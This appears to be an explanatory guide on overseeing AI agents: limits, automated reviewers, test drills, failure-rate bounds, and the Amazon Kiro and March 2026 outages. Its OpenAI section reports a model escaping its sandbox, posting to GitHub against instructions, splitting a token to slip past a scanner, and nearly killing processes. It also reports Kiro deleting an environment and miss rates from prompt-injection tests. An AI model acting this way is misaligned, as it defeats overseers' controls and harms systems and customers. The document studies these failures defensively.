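If software makes nearly all the decisions, it isn't obvious that people still govern the agents. One view is that they do, because people set and revise the limits. Nobody at the retailer examines each of its 8,000 daily orders, but its managers still control prices and return rules.

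Some security chiefs argue this way about cyber defence. At a conference in March 2026, Emma Smith of Vodafone said her team relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and most on automated ones that it can prove over time. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) also quotes Francis deSouza of Google Cloud as saying that human review is too slow for many defence processes when the attacker is an agent. But cyber defence differs from handling a disputed refund, which can wait until morning, because delay during an attack gives the attacker more time.

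Critics reply that a decision isn't governed if nobody can examine it. A limit covers a whole class of actions, so approving it in advance doesn't help a particular customer when the agent refuses her money that the shop owes her. People also can't write limits for situations they haven't imagined. IT Brew quotes David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, who wouldn't let an agent lead its defences today but thinks this may change.

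Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests that people review the AI's logged decisions and record whether they agree, and that the company remove the human step as agreement approaches 100%. This could fail badly when errors are rare. If one migration in 500 is bad, software that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.8% of the time but misses every bad migration. A company that uses this method should measure agreement on the bad cases separately.

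Philosophers have had the same dispute about autonomous weapons. Some hold that careful planning before an attack preserves human control, and others insist on a person's decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
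- **Tracing:** people can trace every outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that tracing requires somebody who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. That person also needs suitable training and a practical way to act, so naming someone arbitrarily isn't enough.

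Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control as depending less on direct intervention than on whether a system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person there may lack the information or the options to affect the outcome. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds two other obstacles, short decision times and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

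The retailer could judge three arrangements for refunds by these conditions:

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every refund in a hurry | Weak, if the reviewer clicks through | Each approval has a name, but perhaps no understanding behind it |
| Only a $100 limit | Responds to the amount, but not to whether the shop owes the money | The head of payments, if she knows what the agent can do |
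| A limit, an automated reviewer and regular revision | Better, because the check includes the customer's complaint | The head of payments, if she also knows how often the reviewer is wrong |

Hurried approval can easily fail both conditions, as it did when testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Advance limits can fail them too. Knight's chief executive signed a certification of the firm's controls in March 2012, although the firm's assessment had never covered a malfunction in the router. His signature made him easy to identify, but it didn't mean anyone understood the risk. A vendor's default setting that nobody at the retailer has read fails for the same reason.

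Kozlovski identifies a gap in the conditions themselves, because the relevant reasons don't always favour one action. If a mixer arrives late and scratched, a refund, a replacement or a discount could each be reasonable. An agent that always offered the discount would still be responding to reasons, but someone at the retailer should have deliberately chosen that policy.

Limits set in advance seem to give real control when the policy owner understands and is willing to accept the worst outcome they allow. The critics are right about actions that could do serious, permanent harm that no fixed limit or recovery plan can contain. The agent should wait for a person to review those actions, however long that takes. If a company has more of these actions than its people can review, it should give its agents less of that work.

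### Who checks the automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can make mistakes, so something has to check it. A second model could do this, but it would need checking too. If two reviewers each missed 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss about 3%. But models from the same developer probably miss some of the same actions, and adding a third wouldn't fix that.

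Outside testers can find some of these blind spots. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks testing auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude in ordinary use, so 7% isn't an estimate of the everyday miss rate.

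Another outside test provides little evidence about how well the reviewer works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. The test provides better evidence for OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

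People can also check the reviewer at their own pace. One person could examine a random 1% of the 40,000 daily requests, including those the reviewer allowed. If one allowed action in 500 were harmful, the sample would contain about 24 harmful actions a month. Sampling would show the policy owner what kinds of mistakes the reviewer makes, though it wouldn't prevent that harm. The person checking the sample would have more time than someone at an approval gate and could see what happened after each action.

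The last check can be a limit that requires no judgment. A $2,000 daily cap on refunds, enforced by the payment system, works even if the agent, its automated reviewer and the person sampling its decisions are all wrong. The retailer should set that cap as if the automated reviewer didn't exist.

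## Check the limits and revise them after a failure

The retailer has written its rules, capped its refunds and given its engineers permission to cut off the agent. So far it has only assumed that these limits work. It should check them in this order:

1. Attempt the forbidden actions in a test system.
2. Restore a backup.
3. Rehearse stopping the agent.
4. Compare the logs with the policy.

The retailer can do the first three before the agent touches the live shop. Comparing logs requires a few weeks of real work.

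### Four checks

An engineer should start by sending the forbidden calls herself, using a copy of the agent's permissions, to a staging gateway with the same rules as production. If she only asks the agent to make the calls, the model may decline, and she won't learn whether the gateway would have blocked them. She tries a $1,400 refund, 14 refunds of $100 on one order, a live migration and a change to the refund limit. She also tries to bypass the gateway with any credential she can find in files the agent can read. Every attempt should fail, and every call that reaches the gateway should appear in its log.

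Then she gives the agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule. She leaves it running for as long as a real task would take, because an agent that stops when first blocked in a five-minute test might find a way around the block after an hour.

Someone other than the lead engineer should do the restore, following the written instructions and using the copy outside the hosting account. The result may change what the agent is allowed to do. The $40 expected loss for a live migration assumes that 95% of the damage can be recovered. If the drill suggests that 85% is more realistic, the expected loss rises to $120, which exceeds the $50 tolerance, so the agent shouldn't run live migrations alone.

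The engineers can rehearse a stop by having the agent write numbered rows to an empty table in staging, then triggering the alert without warning the engineer on call. At least one rehearsal should be at 3 a.m. The engineers should measure the time from the alert to the last row, because queued jobs can keep running after the on-call engineer cancels the key. If those jobs add 90 seconds to the expected 300, an agent deleting one record every three seconds would delete 130 records instead of 100.

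For the log check, somebody samples the calls the gateway allowed and finds the rule that permitted each one. They also compare the gateway's log with the records of the systems behind it. Suppose the payment company's records show 1,412 refunds made with the agent's key last month, but the gateway's log shows 1,409. The three refunds missing from the log need investigating first, because they may have bypassed the gateway.

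### What the measurements show

The retailer can also track a few numbers between checks, but each is easy to misread:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls refused | A sudden change in the agent's work or the rules | Whether the refusals were correct, or which harmful calls got through |
| Number of exceptions | Which limits obstruct ordinary work | Whether the excepted work was safe |
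| Near misses | Which safeguards an error got past before something stopped it | How many near misses nobody noticed |
| Time to stop | How fast people and software reacted in a rehearsal | How long a stop takes if the alert fails |

A fall in the refusal rate from 4% to 1% may mean that the agent improved or that somebody loosened a rule. Near misses are errors that could have caused harm but didn't. If reports of them rise from three a month to 12 after managers promise not to punish anyone, much of the increase is probably due to people reporting more often. The retailer should grade each near miss by the harm it could have done.

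Managers can also spoil a measurement by making it a target. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use in May 2026 after employees gamed it, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. A memo to Amazon's engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, describes counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed metrics, but adds that they have correlated well with useful results. If the retailer rewarded a team for a low refusal rate, the team could most easily earn the reward by loosening the rules.

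### How many clean runs are enough

An agent with no recorded failures may be safe, or it may not have run often enough to fail. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

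The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Confirming the retailer's guess of 0.2% for migrations would therefore take about 1,500 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and confirming 0.2% would take about 2,400 runs in total.

The retailer can combine this bound with its $50 tolerance to see how long a migration record it needs before the agent can work without review:

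| Unrecoverable loss from a bad migration | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at two runs a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (staging) | 25% | About 12 | Six weeks |
| $20,000 (production, better recovery) | 0.25% | 1,200 | 11.5 years |
| $200,000 (production, original recovery) | 0.025% | 12,000 | 115 years |

A good record can therefore justify giving the agent more freedom in staging. The retailer will never collect enough evidence from live migrations to do the same in production, so it has to limit the loss from a failure instead.

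The calculation also assumes that the runs are comparable and independent, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Fifteen hundred refunds for kettles provide little evidence about refunds for ovens. If nobody checked whether the customers were owed the money, those refunds don't count as clean runs.

A new model or tool makes the agent's past record weaker evidence, because the old runs came from a different version. The retailer should start a new count and have the new version repeat old tasks in staging. If it completes 300 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate for those tasks is 1%.

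### When to widen or narrow the agent's freedom

The retailer should widen one limit at a time and decide beforehand what result would justify keeping the change. Suppose the head of payments considers raising the refund limit from $100 to $150, so that the agent can refund a $140 mixer. During a trial, the agent proposes refunds in that range, employees still approve them, and somebody later checks each proposal. If the first 600 proposals are all correct, the error rate is probably below 0.5%, and the expected loss would then be at most 75 cents a refund. The $2,000 daily cap stays in place in case the estimate is wrong.

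Narrowing a permission shouldn't require that much evidence. The retailer should restrict the affected tool immediately if a call bypasses the gateway, a restore fails, a stop takes longer than planned, or there is a serious near miss. The agent can usually keep its other tools, and employees will be more willing to report problems if a report doesn't shut everything down. Before restoring the permission, the engineers should reproduce the failure, show that the new limit stops it, and add that test to the set they run after every change.

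OpenAI took similar steps with a model designed to work alone for long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company allowed limited internal use, then paused access when the model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub.

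Earlier models had stopped when they met such barriers. This partly explains their clean record, which was therefore poor evidence that the sandbox was secure.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A check that looked at each step separately could miss this.

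OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

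OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many runs followed, so outsiders can't calculate a bound on the failure rate. It also acknowledges that a replayed model won't necessarily attempt the same misconduct again, which means some of the improvement could be luck.

One of the misses rated "low-severity" was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill in its pod. The command timed out before it ran. The rating may still be fair if the processes were easy to restart, but the timeout was luck and shouldn't lower the severity rating.

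OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less. Each adjustment could loosen the limit, so the company would need to repeat the replay after each one. OpenAI's later post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, says that stronger monitoring and containment had become more urgent because of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence about another model's hacking ability.

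### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted after engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened because the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

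Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

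Amazon accepts that the permissions were too broad and that an AI tool was involved, but it calls the tool's involvement a coincidence and argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool. That is true of the permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But if the Financial Times is right that the agent chose to delete the environment, the agent's behaviour was also part of the cause.

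Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default, so either someone approved the deletion, someone changed the setting, or the default failed. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests a changed setting, but Amazon's statements don't make clear which happened.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The retailer should specify whether it wants a colleague to review an engineer's role, which might reveal that the role is too broad, or each change, which might catch a deletion.

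The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere within Amazon.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times' reporting cited by Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One of them kept shoppers from checkout, prices and account details for about six hours. Amazon agrees that several outages occurred within a week and that staff discussed them at a meeting, which it describes as routine. It disputes much of the rest:

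| Claim | Who reported it | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | The Financial Times, from an internal document | One of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | The Financial Times | False |
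| For 90 days, changes to 335 critical systems need two reviewers and more documentation | Business Insider, from internal documents | Its public reply doesn't mention these rules |

The Financial Times saw two versions of the internal document. Somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, perhaps because they found it embarrassing or concluded that it was wrong.

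The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the report of a senior sign-off rule, which conflicts with Amazon's denial that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The 90-day rules that NDTV describes, citing Business Insider, could exist without contradicting the denial if they apply to every change, including those written without AI.

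In the one incident that Amazon connects to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still says the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blames user error and admits that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. The tool clearly contributed to the incident, although an engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake.

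This incident also exposes a gap in the retailer's checks. If an engineer uses her own key to carry out bad advice from the agent, the agent makes no forbidden call for the gateway to refuse. The limits on her key and the review of her change still matter, even though a person made the change.

### Who takes the blame

Amazon attributed both events to user error, which placed the responsibility on the people using the tools. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) offers a way to judge whether such blame is fair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies the term to a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

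Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps that should have stayed on. They had made mistakes, and early headlines blamed human error, but the plant's designers had not given them the information they needed, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

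Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses after indicating to technicians that it hadn't delivered a dose. Investigators traced the accidents to a software error and had blamed the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first. Elish argues that misplaced blame is most likely right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly.

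The Kiro case fits her concept only partly. The engineer probably had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since Kiro's users can configure which actions it may take. But the permissions were "broader than expected," so somebody probably didn't know what the role allowed, and Amazon hasn't said who set it up. If an administrator set up the role, calling the incident "user error" is unfair to the engineer. Blaming the user also protects a product that Amazon sells. However, Amazon hasn't publicly named anyone, and it also changed its own safeguards.

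After a failure, the retailer should list every safeguard that could have prevented it and who controlled each one. Suppose a support lead wrongly approves the $1,400 oven refund because her screen shows only an order number. She made the mistake, but engineers designed the screen, and her manager may have given her 200 requests to clear that day. If another competent person in her position would probably have approved it too, retraining her won't prevent the next wrong refund.

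### Whether extra review lasts

Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the retail systems, announced the extra checks as "temporary safety practices" while the company invested in "more durable solutions", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. Those solutions would include fixed automatic checks and checks by AI agents. If the 90 days started with the meeting on 10 March, they ended in early June. Amazon doesn't seem to have announced whether it then dropped, extended or replaced the rules.

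Amazon had reasons to drop the rules. In April, when they would still have applied, it was tracking AI use across more than 2,100 retail engineering teams and expected at least 25 of them to increase their output tenfold that year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarises another Business Insider report. Higher output would have meant more changes to review. Engineers also reported handling more urgent incidents, according to the Indian Express. Amazon had announced 16,000 job cuts in January, but it denies that the cuts contributed to the disruptions.

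The retailer would face the same pressure on a smaller scale. If its engineers make 60 changes a week to checkout and payments, reviewing each one a second time at $20 per review costs $1,200 a week, or about $15,400 over 90 days. If agents help them triple the number of changes, the weekly cost rises to $3,600, and tired reviewers catch fewer problems.

It would also be hard to tell whether the money was well spent. Companies usually add reviews after an especially bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway, so fewer outages during the 90 days wouldn't prove that the second reviewer had prevented any.

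OpenAI's monitor may last longer because it doesn't need a person to review every action, but staff can gradually weaken it by making it interrupt less often. Extra human review seems most useful as a temporary measure while engineers build a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

The retailer should therefore set a condition for ending the review as well as a date. After a bad migration, it could require two reviewers until the release system rejects any script that deletes more than 100 records without a separate approval. An engineer would have to show that the system rejects the script that caused the accident. If the check isn't ready after 90 days, the head of engineering must either renew the review in writing or stop the agent from preparing live migrations.
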